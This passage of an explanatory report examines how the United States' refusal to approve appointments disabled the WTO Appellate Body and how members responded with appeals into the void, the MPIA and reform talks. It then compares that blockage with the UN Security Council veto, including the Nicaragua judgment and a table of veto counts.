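The American delegation said its refusal to reappoint Servansing had nothing to do with him personally. From October 2018 the three remaining judges had to sit on every appeal, so one illness or conflict of interest could have stopped a case. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear New Appeals* (2020) explains that the body could not hear new appeals after Bhatia and Graham left, because only one judge remained and the Understanding requires three.

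Every date in the table except Kim's was known years ahead. Almost two and a half years passed between the first empty seat and the loss of the quorum, and the other WTO members spent that time trying to find out what the United States would accept.

### The American case

The fullest statement of the American position is the *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts the country's trade negotiations and argues its WTO cases.

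USTR's argument is based on consent. Article 3.2 of the Understanding provides that rulings cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations in the agreements. A ruling can put pressure on the United States to change a law that Congress has passed. USTR has no objection if American negotiators accepted the obligation behind the ruling and Congress approved it. But if the judges invented the obligation, USTR objects even if the rule is a good one, because Americans are then living under a rule that came from "three individuals sitting in Geneva" whom no voter can remove.

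USTR then lists occasions on which, in its view, the Appellate Body broke rules that bound the judges themselves:

- Article 17.5 allows no appeal to take longer than 90 days. The Appellate Body mostly kept to this until 2011, then routinely missed the deadline without consulting the parties, and some appeals took more than a year. A winning state gets no compensation for the time it waits, because WTO remedies apply only to the future.
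- The DSB alone appoints judges, for at most two terms. But Rule 15 of the procedures that the Appellate Body wrote for itself let departing judges finish appeals they had begun. Some stayed for more than a year, and since their pay lasted only as long as the appeal, USTR saw a conflict of interest.
- Article 17.6 limits appeals to questions of law. USTR complained that the judges also reviewed facts, including what a country's own statutes mean.
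- The judges gave opinions on points that they did not need to settle in order to decide the case, and parties to later disputes then cited these against the United States.

Many of these complaints involve precedent. WTO rulings formally bind only the parties to a dispute, and only the membership can adopt interpretations that apply to everyone. In 2008, however, the Appellate Body held that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. USTR points out that this phrase appears in none of the WTO agreements. Under this approach, a mistaken reading in one case can bind a country that had no chance to argue against it, and correcting the mistake requires the whole membership to agree. USTR argues that this also harms negotiation, because a government that can win a concession from judges has less reason to offer other governments something in return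 for it.

The dispute over "zeroing" shows how much money can depend on an interpretation. A government may put a duty on imports sold below their normal value, often the price in the exporter's home market, if those imports injure its own industry. Suppose a firm charges $100 for a machine at home and exports two to the United States, one for $80 and one for $120. With zeroing, the American authorities count $20 of dumping on the first machine and nothing on the second, so the dumping margin is $20 on exports worth $200, or 10 per cent. Without zeroing, the second sale offsets the first and the authorities find no dumping.

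The Appellate Body prohibited zeroing in a series of cases. USTR replies that the Antidumping Agreement contains no such prohibition, that the negotiators never agreed to one, and that the agreement requires WTO judges to accept a government's interpretation if it is permissible, even when they would prefer another. The last point is probably USTR's strongest legal argument, because the drafters foresaw that the text would allow more than one reading.

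USTR made a similar complaint about the term "public body". WTO rules restrict subsidies from a government "or any public body". The United States wanted the term to cover any company that a government controls. The Appellate Body required the company to have governmental authority, which is harder to show for many of China's state-owned firms. One appeal judge dissented, taking a view close to the American one.

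The United States also defends more cases than any other member. By 2020 other members had filed 155 disputes against it, more than a quarter of the total, and no other member had faced as many as 100. USTR cites analyses in which up to about 90 per cent of the cases that members pursued against the United States ended in a finding against some American measure, or five to six findings a year. That does not by itself show bias, because complaining states choose which cases to bring and usually win, whoever the defendant is. The United States has also won many cases as a complainant. In *Advancing America’s Interests at the World Trade Organization’s 14th Ministerial Conference*, Shaw (2026), who litigated for the United States at the WTO and later advised President Trump on trade, counts more than 20 American victories against China alone.

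These complaints predate Trump. The page accompanying USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Report on the WTO Appellate Body* lists American papers and objections going back to 2002, including a 2003 protest over the ruling against President George W. Bush's steel tariffs and a 2011 protest, under Obama, over the term "public body". Six former trade representatives wrote in 2016 that administrations of both parties had been seriously concerned. President Biden's administration kept up the refusals after 2021, and USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) fairly describes the concerns as having lasted across administrations.

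In 2026 the United States was still making the argument about consent, but it was less hopeful about a remedy. According to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), filling the Appellate Body's seats would restore the conditions that had caused the problems. The delegation suggested that members first consider whether a reformed system was possible at all. In January, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had complained that the United States often had to change its laws to comply with WTO decisions, according to Do Hyun-jung's *Was This Why It Blocked for Seven Years?* (2026) in the Korean newspaper Herald Business.

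### What other members and scholars replied

Some American complaints are hard to deny. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, appeals may "in no case" exceed 90 days, but they took longer. The US Trade Representative noted that several other members shared its complaints about the missed deadline, the Appellate Body's use of precedent, its unnecessary opinions and its review of domestic law.

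Defenders of the Appellate Body mostly argue that its judges had a difficult job and unclear instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* reports that judges, WTO members and some scholars have said that the body had too few resources, that the agreements are often vague, and that interpreting treaties leaves room for judgment. A large appeal can involve dozens of separate claims. Appeals had started to miss the deadline when the bench was full, and the refusals to appoint judges made the delays worse after 2017 because fewer judges had to do the work.

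The objection to Rule 15 is weaker. The Appellate Body adopted the rule in 1996, and the United States took part in the system for two decades before citing the rule as a reason to refuse appointments. Other courts, including the International Court of Justice, also let judges finish cases they have begun after their terms end. Without such a rule, the parties might have to argue an appeal again before new judges. The rule also limits what an opponent can gain by letting terms run out mid-case.

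WTO members have conflicting interests in precedent. A government that has lost an argument would like a fresh hearing in the next case, but an exporter planning a factory would rather know that the rules will be read the same way. Lawyers for every large trading power, including the United States, also cite old rulings when these help them.

The charge of overreach is the most serious and the hardest to judge from outside. Everyone accepts that the judges may not add obligations. But when a treaty is silent or ambiguous, judges have to make a choice, whether or not they find an obligation in it. On zeroing, the Appellate Body relied partly on the Antidumping Agreement's requirement of a "fair comparison" between prices, so its rulings had some basis in the text. Competent trade lawyers still disagree about whether it read too much into those words. The American list of 56 examples cannot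 settle the question, because each example shows overreach only if the American reading of the text was correct.

Some critics doubted that legal principle was the real motive. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), on a trade-law blog, called the report "sophomoric" and replied that the United States was the persistent violator of WTO rules. Okim and Akpamgbo describe the United States as a "sore loser" that resented losing to China in the 2011 case about public bodies. Another view, which Do reports, is that the United States holds back appointments as leverage to keep its freedom to protect domestic industry. Even if the United States resented losing, it may still have been right that the judges went too far.

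Hillman, whom the United States had dropped from the Appellate Body, gave a more structural explanation in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020). Members had brought nearly 600 disputes to a strong court, but the WTO was weak at negotiating new rules. In a national system, a legislature that dislikes a judgment can rewrite the statute. WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation by a three-fourths majority, but they have never used this power to correct the Appellate Body. Unpopular rulings therefore stood, and a government that strongly objected had few effective responses short of attacking the court.

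### The Walker compromise

In early 2019 the members asked David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, to find terms on which the United States would let appointments resume. He consulted for most of the year, and that autumn turned the results into a draft decision for the General Council, the meeting of all members that runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. The draft took up the American complaints one at a time:

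- Appeals would end within 90 days unless the parties agreed to an extension.
- A judge would receive no new cases in the last 60 days of a term, and could finish an appeal afterwards only if the hearing had already taken place.
- The meaning of a country's domestic law would count as fact, which the Appellate Body could not review.
- The judges would decide only issues that the parties had raised, and only as far as the dispute required.
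- Rulings would not create precedent, though panels should take earlier ones into account where they were relevant.
- The selection of a new judge would start automatically 180 days before a term ended.

Most of this gave the United States the rules it had said it wanted, or repeated existing rules. The automatic start of selections was for the other members, because it would have removed the step at which the United States was blocking appointments. The final choice of a judge would still have needed consensus.

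The United States rejected the draft at the General Council in December 2019, about a day before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. It objected that the judges had ignored clear rules before and that members had not explained why. In a February 2020 report, USTR argued that new rules would be "futile" until members understood why the old ones had failed, since judges who overreached could undermine the new ones too.

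The Dispute Settlement Understanding already limited appeals to 90 days, and a second text repeating that limit would not obviously have worked better. But the United States did not propose wording that would satisfy it, and USTR wrote that its report was meant to examine the problem, "not dictate solutions". The other members therefore could not tell what offer the United States would accept, or whether it wanted a more obedient Appellate Body or preferred to have none.

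Later talks did not resolve this. At a conference in June 2022, ministers committed to having a fully working dispute system by 2024, but they missed that date. By June 2026 the EU's diplomatic service was telling the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body that reform work should resume "when the conditions are ripe". Colombia's group argues that members should fill the seats while they discuss reform. The United States replied in November 2026 that it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body during such discussions.

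### Whether members could have voted

About four-fifths of the WTO's members want the Appellate Body's seats filled. Article IX of the WTO's founding agreement allows a majority vote when consensus fails, but these members do not use it to outvote the United States.

A footnote to that article states that when the General Council meets as the DSB, it takes decisions "only in accordance with" Article 2.4 of the Understanding, which requires consensus. So the DSB cannot decide appointments by vote, however large the majority.

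Some trade lawyers, including Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann, nevertheless argued that members could fill the seats by majority vote. Their argument is roughly that Article 17.2 makes filling vacancies a duty shared by all members, which one member's objection should not be able to cancel. They read the footnote as covering the General Council only when it sits as the DSB. If the DSB cannot do its job, they argued, the Council could meet under its own name and vote, or the ministers could vote, because they have authority over all matters under the WTO agreements.

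However, Article 17.2 names the DSB as the body that makes appointments. The same 166 delegations attend both meetings, so if they could avoid the consensus rule by meeting under a different name, the footnote would have no purpose. Lawyers usually avoid readings that make part of a treaty pointless. The argument from duty is better, but it shows only that the United States may be breaking an obligation, and leaves open who has the power to act in its place.

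Members could also try to adopt a binding interpretation declaring that the consensus rule does not cover appointments. This requires three-fourths of the membership, or 125 of 166, so the 132 sponsors would have enough votes. But the founding agreement forbids members to use interpretations to get around the amendment procedure, and amending the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires consensus, which the United States could also block.

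Members could still have voted to appoint judges and left the United States to protest that the appointments were unlawful. They never tried, probably as much for political reasons as for legal ones. WTO members have hardly ever voted, and many governments value consensus because they expect to need it to block decisions they oppose. Shaw complains that India alone could hold up more than 160 members over duties on electronic transmissions. A government in India's position would hesitate to help establish that a majority can override an objection.

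Even a successful vote to appoint judges over American protests might not have been worth the risk. It could have driven the largest economy in the system out of the WTO, which President Trump had said in 2018 he might leave if it did not "shape up". The new judges would have had little authority in Washington, and the United States could have rejected each of their rulings on the ground that the court was not properly constituted. Members who only wanted appeals among themselves could arrange them without a vote, and some did so in 2020 through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA).

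### The rule, the judges or American interests

This case has three competing explanations: the drafters made a mistake with the appointment rule, the judges provoked the United States through their own conduct, or the United States' aims had changed since 1995.

The rule explains how the United States could do this, but not why it happened when it did, because the rule had been the same since 1995. It also does not explain why no other member used the rule this way, although the EU and China have also lost important cases.

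The judges' conduct explains more of the timing. Complaints built up over the years, from safeguards and zeroing to public bodies and late rulings, and both American parties came to share them. That helps explain why Biden did not lift the blockade Trump had imposed. But the judges' behaviour did not change sharply between November 2016, when the United States helped to appoint two new judges, and the following summer, when it refused to consider any. A new administration had taken office in between, which suggests that the United States went from objecting to particular judges to refusing all of them because its policy had shifted.

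Shaw's testimony to Congress in March 2026 describes how American interests have changed. The United States built the trading system when it wanted to rebuild Europe and tie its allies together. It now worries about dependence on China, and she argues that it needs freedom to favour its own suppliers and those of its friends. The WTO, which aims to open trade among all its members, including China, no longer suits that purpose. She also suggests that the WTO's inability to negotiate serious new rules "may inadvertently benefit" the United States, because other countries cannot use such rules to constrain it. She is speaking for herself, eight years after the fact, so her testimony is better evidence of how some American officials see the WTO now than of why the government acted in 2017.

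The effects of the judges' conduct and of American interests are hard to separate, even in principle. The ruling on public bodies mattered so much because China had become a huge exporter with many state-owned firms. Without China's rise, the same ruling might have drawn only a recorded protest. As in the previous section's worked example, losing in court became more damaging to the United States at about the same time as its prospects outside the system seemed to improve, and we cannot tell from one history how it would have acted if only one of these had changed. If the United States had accepted Walker's draft, that would have been good evidence that the judges' conduct was the main cause. Its refusal is consistent both with the view that it wanted no appeal court and with its own account, that it had stopped trusting judges to follow any text.

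The role of the consensus rule is easier to establish because it follows from the treaty and doesn't require guessing at motives. If appointments had needed only a majority vote, or if judges had stayed until members chose their successors, one member's objection could not have left the Appellate Body without judges. The United States might then have ignored adverse rulings, stopped paying its share of the WTO's budget or left the organization, but each of these would have been more conspicuous than objecting once a month, and probably more expensive.

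## What WTO members did once appeals stopped

Panels kept hearing cases after the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. But a member that lost before a panel could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the defunct body. The United States had given every member this option by blocking appointments, and several members that wanted the Appellate Body restored have used it.

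### How many disputes members still bring

A WTO dispute begins when one member formally asks another for consultations. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted about seven such requests a year in 2020–22, against an average of 24 a year over the previous 25 years. The pace has since picked up, with 22 new disputes in the two years to March 2026, according to WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala in the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The Jakarta Post gives a total of 55 new disputes since the Appellate Body stopped working.

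| Period | New disputes | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to October 2019 | 590 | 24 |
| 2020–22 | 22 | 7 |
| Two years to March 2026 | 22 | 11 |
| December 2019 to October 2026 | 55 | 8 |

Complaints fell even compared with the years just before appeals stopped. Fiorini, Hoekman and colleagues (2020), in *WTO Dispute Settlement and the Appellate Body*, list complaints for 2017–19 that add up to 72, which is also 24 a year. However, those years included a wave of complaints about the steel and aluminium tariffs of President Trump's first term, and the pandemic began just after them.

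Members filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019. Six of the 2025 complaints concerned the new American tariffs. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, expresses doubt that the increase holds any broad lesson.

Complaints against the United States seem to have fallen most. Fiorini and colleagues counted 155 disputes against the United States and 85 against the EU by October 2019. Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, counted 165 and 98 by September 2025. On these counts, complaints fell from an average of about six a year to fewer than two for the United States, and from a little over three to a little over two for the EU. One would expect this difference if governments avoid suing a member that can block the result, because many of the EU's trading partners can still get a binding ruling against it. But the two counts may classify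 cases differently, and Comerma found that complaints against the United States peaked in the WTO's early years, which raises the earlier average and exaggerates the fall.

### Who appeals into the void

Panels issued 25 reports in 2020–22. In five of those disputes, the parties had agreed to send any appeal to arbitration. In 18 of the other 20, one party appealed into the void. Members had appealed about 90 per cent of panel reports in the years before, so they were not appealing more often. But an appeal now stopped the case instead of moving it to the next stage.

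The United States made eight of the 18 appeals, India made three, and Morocco, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, the EU, Pakistan and China made one each. Defendants filed 17 of them, because a complainant usually gains nothing by blocking a report that rejects its claims. Pahis compares the result to a coin toss that the defendant wins either way.

The head of the WTO's legal affairs division, quoted in the Mail & Guardian, said there had been 25 appeals into the void by September 2026, four of them in the past year. If he counted the way Pahis did, members made 18 such appeals in the first three years and only seven in the almost four years since. But the two may have counted differently. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) already counted 25 disputes with pending appeals at the end of 2022, presumably because it included appeals filed before the court closed. Appeals would also fall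 if panels issued fewer reports.

Some members do let rulings stand. In the two years to March 2026, the DSB adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight others themselves. Members can also use a ruling as a deadline for bargaining. In July 2026, a panel reported on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles. According to the WTO, Türkiye and China have since asked the DSB to delay adopting the report while they look for a settlement, most recently until 17 December.

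### An American appeal and a European one

On 24 February 2026 the United States refused for the 95th time to let members start filling the Appellate Body's seats. At the same meeting it appealed to the Appellate Body against a panel ruling in DS623, which had upheld China's complaint about clean energy tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Kanth (2026) calls the move "rather contradictory" in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

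The United States could stop the report on its own only by appealing. The American delegation mainly criticised China, arguing that the panel had missed a chance to address Chinese policies aimed at dominating important industries. China praised the panel's work and regretted the appeal. The appeal has no expected end date, although the United States had long complained about appeals that took more than 90 days. Until it ends, China cannot get permission to retaliate.

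The EU had done much the same to Indonesia the previous September. In DS618, a panel ruled against EU duties meant to offset subsidies on Indonesian biodiesel. The EU appealed before the DSB could adopt the report, even though it had led the creation of the MPIA, whose members promise not to appeal into the void against one another. Indonesia accused the EU of acting against the MPIA's principles. The EU replied that it had repeatedly invited Indonesia to join, and that Indonesia had appealed into the void after losing to the EU in DS592, a case about raw materials. Kanth (2025), in *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty*, reports both sides' arguments.

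The EU's point about reciprocity was reasonable, because opponents that blocked its victories would have less reason to join the MPIA if it obeyed rulings in their favor. But the EU, a leading defender of binding rulings, therefore accepts them only in disputes with members that have made the same promise. Two months later, the EU and Indonesia both appealed in DS616, a dispute over stainless steel. In August 2026, by contrast, the EU welcomed a report that upheld "almost all aspects" of its duties on Indonesian fatty acid, according to The Brussels Times' *EU defends stance as WTO panel finds limited flaw in anti-dumping investigation* (2026).

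### A substitute court for those who join

Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding lets members settle a dispute by arbitration if both sides agree, and it leaves most of the procedure to them. In April 2020 nineteen members, counting the EU as one, used this article to create the MPIA. It works as follows:

1. Members of the MPIA promise in advance not to appeal to the Appellate Body in disputes with one another while it has too few judges to hear them.
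2. A panel hears each case as usual. If neither side appeals, both accept the report, and the DSB adopts it by negative consensus.
3. If one side appeals, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the case. The selection follows the Appellate Body's old method, which includes rotation.
4. The arbitrators may rule only on points of law that the parties have raised and that the dispute requires. The rules ask them to finish within 90 days.
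5. The award binds both sides without a decision by the DSB. The usual rules on compliance and retaliation then apply.

Governments have to make the promise before a dispute begins, when they don't know whether they will be suing or defending and so have reason to want a fair procedure. A government that already expects to lose a particular case would rather be able to file an appeal that no one can hear.

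The MPIA's limits on its arbitrators address several American complaints about the Appellate Body, but the United States has not joined. Members choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so one member could in principle block a new pool, a weakness carried over from the old system. They did agree on an updated pool that took effect in June 2025.

Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova brought the arbitration scheme's membership to 61 in March 2026, counting the EU and its member states separately. Cambodia has since become the 62nd member, and the group now covers 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Japan and the United Kingdom stayed out at first but have since joined.

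By March 2026 the MPIA had resolved only two appeals. In the first, the EU challenged Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia had opened its dumping investigation using prices in the United Kingdom rather than in the exporters' home markets, and the panel faulted it for not explaining why this was appropriate. Colombia appealed in October 2022, and the arbitrators issued their award before Christmas. Howse writes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that they gave real effect to the Antidumping Agreement's clause on permissible interpretations, which the United States had accused the Appellate Body of ignoring in its rulings on zeroing.

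The second appeal, DS611, concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights. China told the DSB in September 2025 that it had fully complied with the award, though it did not find the reasoning persuasive. The EU, which had brought the case, said it would check whether China had complied. If it did, a very large power changed its conduct after losing in a court it had joined voluntarily. That would be better evidence that the MPIA works than its membership figures.

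Türkiye was not a member of the MPIA, but in 2022 it agreed with the EU to arbitrate an appeal over Turkish rules on medicines. The agreement also covered a case about EU restrictions on steel imports, so each government had brought one case and was defending the other. They negotiated their own way of choosing arbitrators, from a mix of former Appellate Body judges and people in the MPIA pool. Such an agreement is harder to reach when only one side has something to lose if appeals go unheard.

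Okonjo-Iweala argues that the MPIA should not be judged by its number of appeals, because its main achievement is its members' promise not to appeal into the void. Pahis's figures give this some support. In the five disputes of 2020–22 in which the parties had to take any appeal to arbitration, the defendant appealed only twice. But the promise does not cover disputes with WTO members outside the MPIA. In those disputes, either side can still appeal into the void, as the EU, China and Pakistan all did in those years.

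### Retaliating without permission

The EU also adopted Regulation 2021/167, which took effect in February 2021 and allows it to impose countermeasures, such as higher tariffs, on members that block rulings in its favour. The EU can use this power when it has won before a panel and the other side has appealed to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear the case, and refused to arbitrate the appeal instead. In 2023, the European Commission consulted businesses about using it against Indonesia over nickel ore, the subject of DS592.

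The regulation gives governments outside the MPIA a reason not to block rulings, which the MPIA cannot do. The regulation is legally awkward, because the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires members to get the DSB's permission before they retaliate. The EU relies instead on the general international law of countermeasures, which lets a state answer another's breach with a proportionate breach of its own. The threat depends on the size of the EU's market. Indonesia, whose victory in DS618 the EU blocked, could pass the same law, but it would deter far fewer governments.

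### What insiders thought of the old court

In the summer before the Appellate Body stopped, Fiorini, Hoekman, Mavroidis, Saluste and Wolfe surveyed people who worked with WTO disputes. They sent 35 questions to every delegation and to lawyers and business groups, and received 168 responses. Officials from 25 of 136 governments replied, counting the EU as one.

Respondents overwhelmingly wanted a compulsory system with binding rulings, and most thought an appeal court necessary for coherent case law. But 42 per cent thought the Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate. Half of the Geneva officials involved in disputes and 60 per cent of the law-firm respondents held this view. More than three-quarters of those Geneva officials thought it had sometimes acted inconsistently with the Dispute Settlement Understanding. The American complaint therefore had wider support than was apparent from debates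 in the Dispute Settlement Body, although no other government backed the American remedy.

The sample is small and self-selected. No American, Chinese or Japanese official replied, and some of the percentages rest on very few people. Fiorini and colleagues also found that some 60 per cent of members had not spoken once in the DSB about the appointments between 2017 and September 2019, and that about 80 per cent brought no complaint in those years. They concluded that most members cared little whether the court survived. Small states may also keep quiet because larger ones are already arguing their case, but when many members are indifferent to a body, few will give up much to defend it.

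### Four years of reform talks

Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) traces the talks on repairing the dispute system, for which ministers had set a 2024 deadline. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, led informal talks from February 2023. The United States contributed a paper without proposals that July. Guatemala reportedly dismissed Molina in February 2024, and his talks ended. Usha Dwarka-Canabady, the ambassador of Mauritius, led a new round from May. Members had made some progress by December, chiefly on helping developing countries use the system, but they missed the deadline. The blog had found no report of further progress by September 2026.

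A ministerial conference in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform. *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026) reports that hopes rose in April when Brazil's ambassador took over as chair of the DSB. Since then members have held information sessions, including one in October on making panel reports final. Abolishing appeals in this way would end appeals into the void, but every government would lose its current means of blocking a ruling against it. The United States would also have to agree to the change.

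Howse suggested another design, in which the United States could opt out of the appeal court and accept its authority case by case. He expected other members to treat its rulings as persuasive anyway, much as they treat those of the International Court of Justice.

### Whether the system still works

In October 2026 Okonjo-Iweala said the "most frustrating myth" was that the dispute system is not functioning, though she accepted that people were right to worry about the void. Howse had argued in 2023 that the system was "not as broken as often claimed". Members kept bringing cases, and panels kept following the Appellate Body's case law, which some in Washington had hoped to be rid of. Howse also pointed out that the old system often failed to secure compliance. The EU endured years of retaliation rather than give way over hormone-treated beef and bananas. Antigua won the right to suspend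 American intellectual property rights in a dispute over online gambling, but never found a way to use it.

These examples show that the old court was weaker than its admirers remember. Still, countries that won there got a binding ruling and the right to retaliate, and a winner now gets neither if its opponent appeals into the void. Howse was impressed by the "steady stream" of cases, but it was less than a third of the earlier rate.

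Brazil's complaint about American tariffs illustrates both views. Brazil thought the case worth bringing, but Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains that the United States can appeal into the void if it loses, so Brazil is also pressing for direct talks. The article adds that the American Supreme Court struck down Trump's general tariffs in February 2026, and his government then turned to another statute. A national court thus forced a change that a WTO panel could not have imposed against American resistance. The United States, for its part, told the DSB in September 2025 that its own WTO victories often brought no real benefit to the industries concerned, and that it was looking at other tools.

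It is hard to tell how much of this follows from the loss of appeals, because the same years brought the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a new round of tariffs. In the first half of 2026, governments introduced 333 measures that restrict or hamper trade, more than in all of 2025, according to WAM's *New trade-restrictive measures surge but WTO members step up trade facilitation efforts* (2026). More barriers give members more to complain about, but a government that fears American retaliation may choose not to complain. Neither Pahis nor Comerma estimates how much members would have complied or traded if appeals had continued.

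Comparing pairs of WTO members avoids part of the problem, because the pandemic and the tariffs affected governments both inside and outside the MPIA. Disputes between its early members made up about a quarter of all cases in 1995–2019. Eight of the 22 disputes filed in 2020–22 (36 per cent) were between MPIA members, though this count uses a slightly larger membership. The higher share is consistent with governments preferring to sue where a ruling could still bind. But if three of those eight cases had involved a government outside the MPIA, the share would have been slightly below a quarter.

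## The veto in the UN Security Council

The United States stopped the WTO's appeal court by using a rule that was probably never meant for that purpose. The drafters of the UN Charter deliberately gave five states a veto in the Security Council, because those states would not have joined a body that could act against them.

Obstruction also works differently in the two organisations. The Security Council's members are states, so it has no judges whose seats could fall empty. A permanent member vetoes one decision at a time, and the Council continues to meet and decide other matters. But a single veto can end a body the Council has created, such as a peacekeeping mission or a panel of sanctions experts, by blocking the renewal of its mandate.

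### The bargain of 1945

Any member of the council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action, and the United States never joined the League. At Yalta in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed that in the new organisation only the permanent members would have a veto, and only on matters of substance. Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council's work, writes in *Living with the Veto* (2026) that the veto was meant to give the great powers a stake in the organisation and to let them stop military action that might involve their own forces.

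Smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. They argued that it violated the equality of states, and that naming permanent members would tie the organisation to the balance of power of 1945. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, tore up his copy of the draft after telling them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. The governments sponsoring the conference stated that the permanent members "could not be expected" to accept a duty to act on decisions they had not agreed to.

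Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a decision on substance to have nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this would let a permanent member defeat a draft by abstaining, but since its first years the Council has not treated an abstention as a veto. A draft can therefore pass with nine elected members in favour and all five permanent members abstaining.

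A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft had enough votes to pass without it. In March 2026 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the United States had vetoed a Russian draft on the Middle East, but the draft had only four votes in favour and would have failed anyway. Procedural decisions are exempt from the veto, but permanent members have sometimes vetoed the decision to treat a question as procedural so that they could then veto the proposal itself. A British government paper, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), notes that people sometimes call this the "double veto".

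Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block an amendment that would take away its veto. Amendments are possible when the five agree, and one enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen in 1965.

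### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) also makes an exception to the veto. A party to a dispute "shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a related provision about regional settlement. The rule applies the old principle that nobody should judge their own case.

The exception does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can order sanctions or authorise force. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends talks, for example, but can veto coercive measures against it. The drafters therefore removed the veto mainly from decisions that would harm the permanent member least.

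Even this limited duty fell out of use. Security Council Report, drawing on the Council's official record of its practice, counts eight cases in which members complied between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by the United Kingdom and one by Egypt. One scholar found 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. The best-known later example of compliance is from 1960, when Argentina cited the rule and did not vote on a resolution about Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory.

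When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in March 2014, no other Council member said in its explanation of vote that Russia should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have feared losing their own right to vote in later disputes. More states have raised the point since Russia vetoed two draft resolutions on Ukraine in 2022. Norway argued that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter", and in 2024 UN members called in general terms for full adherence to Article 27(3).

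The rule is still in the Charter, and legal scholar Akira Kato argues that it still binds. But the Charter does not define a "dispute" or a party to one, and it is often unclear which chapter a resolution falls under. No outside judge settles these questions before a vote. In practice, compliance with the rule depends on the state it is meant to restrain, and on other powerful states that have their own reasons not to insist on it.

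### Enforcing the Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. It rejected the American claim to have acted in collective self-defence of Nicaragua's neighbours. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations, with the amount to be set later.

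The United States did neither. It had already left the proceedings and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In October 1986 it enacted a further $100 million in aid for the Contras.

Nicaragua went to the Security Council in July and again in October, the second time expressly under Article 94, the Charter's provision on judgments that the losing party does not obey. Each time, the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment. Both votes were 11 to 1, with France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstaining, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). On 3 November the General Assembly also called for compliance, by 94 votes to 3, but it could not compel it. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after an election brought in a government on better terms with Washington.

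The United States was plainly a party to the dispute, but it was not clearly bound to abstain, because the duty to abstain applies to Chapter VI of the Charter and Article 94 is in Chapter XIV. One could argue that a mere call for compliance belongs under Chapter VI in substance, and Nicaragua's supporters had a fair case in July, when the draft did not depend on Article 94. It would have been harder to argue that the duty covered a binding order to enforce the judgment.

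The Charter leaves enforcement of World Court judgments to the Security Council's ordinary voting rules, so the Court can rule against a permanent member, but that member can then veto enforcement. In the WTO, by contrast, the loser of a case cannot block the winner's request to retaliate. The Security Council has never ordered measures under Article 94 to enforce a judgment.

### How often the permanent members have used it

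The permanent members had cast at least 323 vetoes by the end of October 2026.

| Period | USSR/Russia | United States | United Kingdom | China | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–69 | 103 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 111 |
| 1970–89 | 11 | 67 | 27 | 2 | 14 | 121 |
| 1990–2009 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| 2010–October 2026 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 66 |
| Total | 158 | 94 | 30 | 23 | 18 | 323 |

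The table's periods follow SCProcedure's list. Its later figures add the Russian and Chinese vetoes of 17 September and the Russian veto of 30 October to the totals in SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to 7 April, so the 2026 figure is a minimum. The table leaves out two vetoes cast in private meetings on choosing a Secretary-General. The UN's own record, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, omits three vetoes of amendments from 2023 and 2025 that SCProcedure includes.

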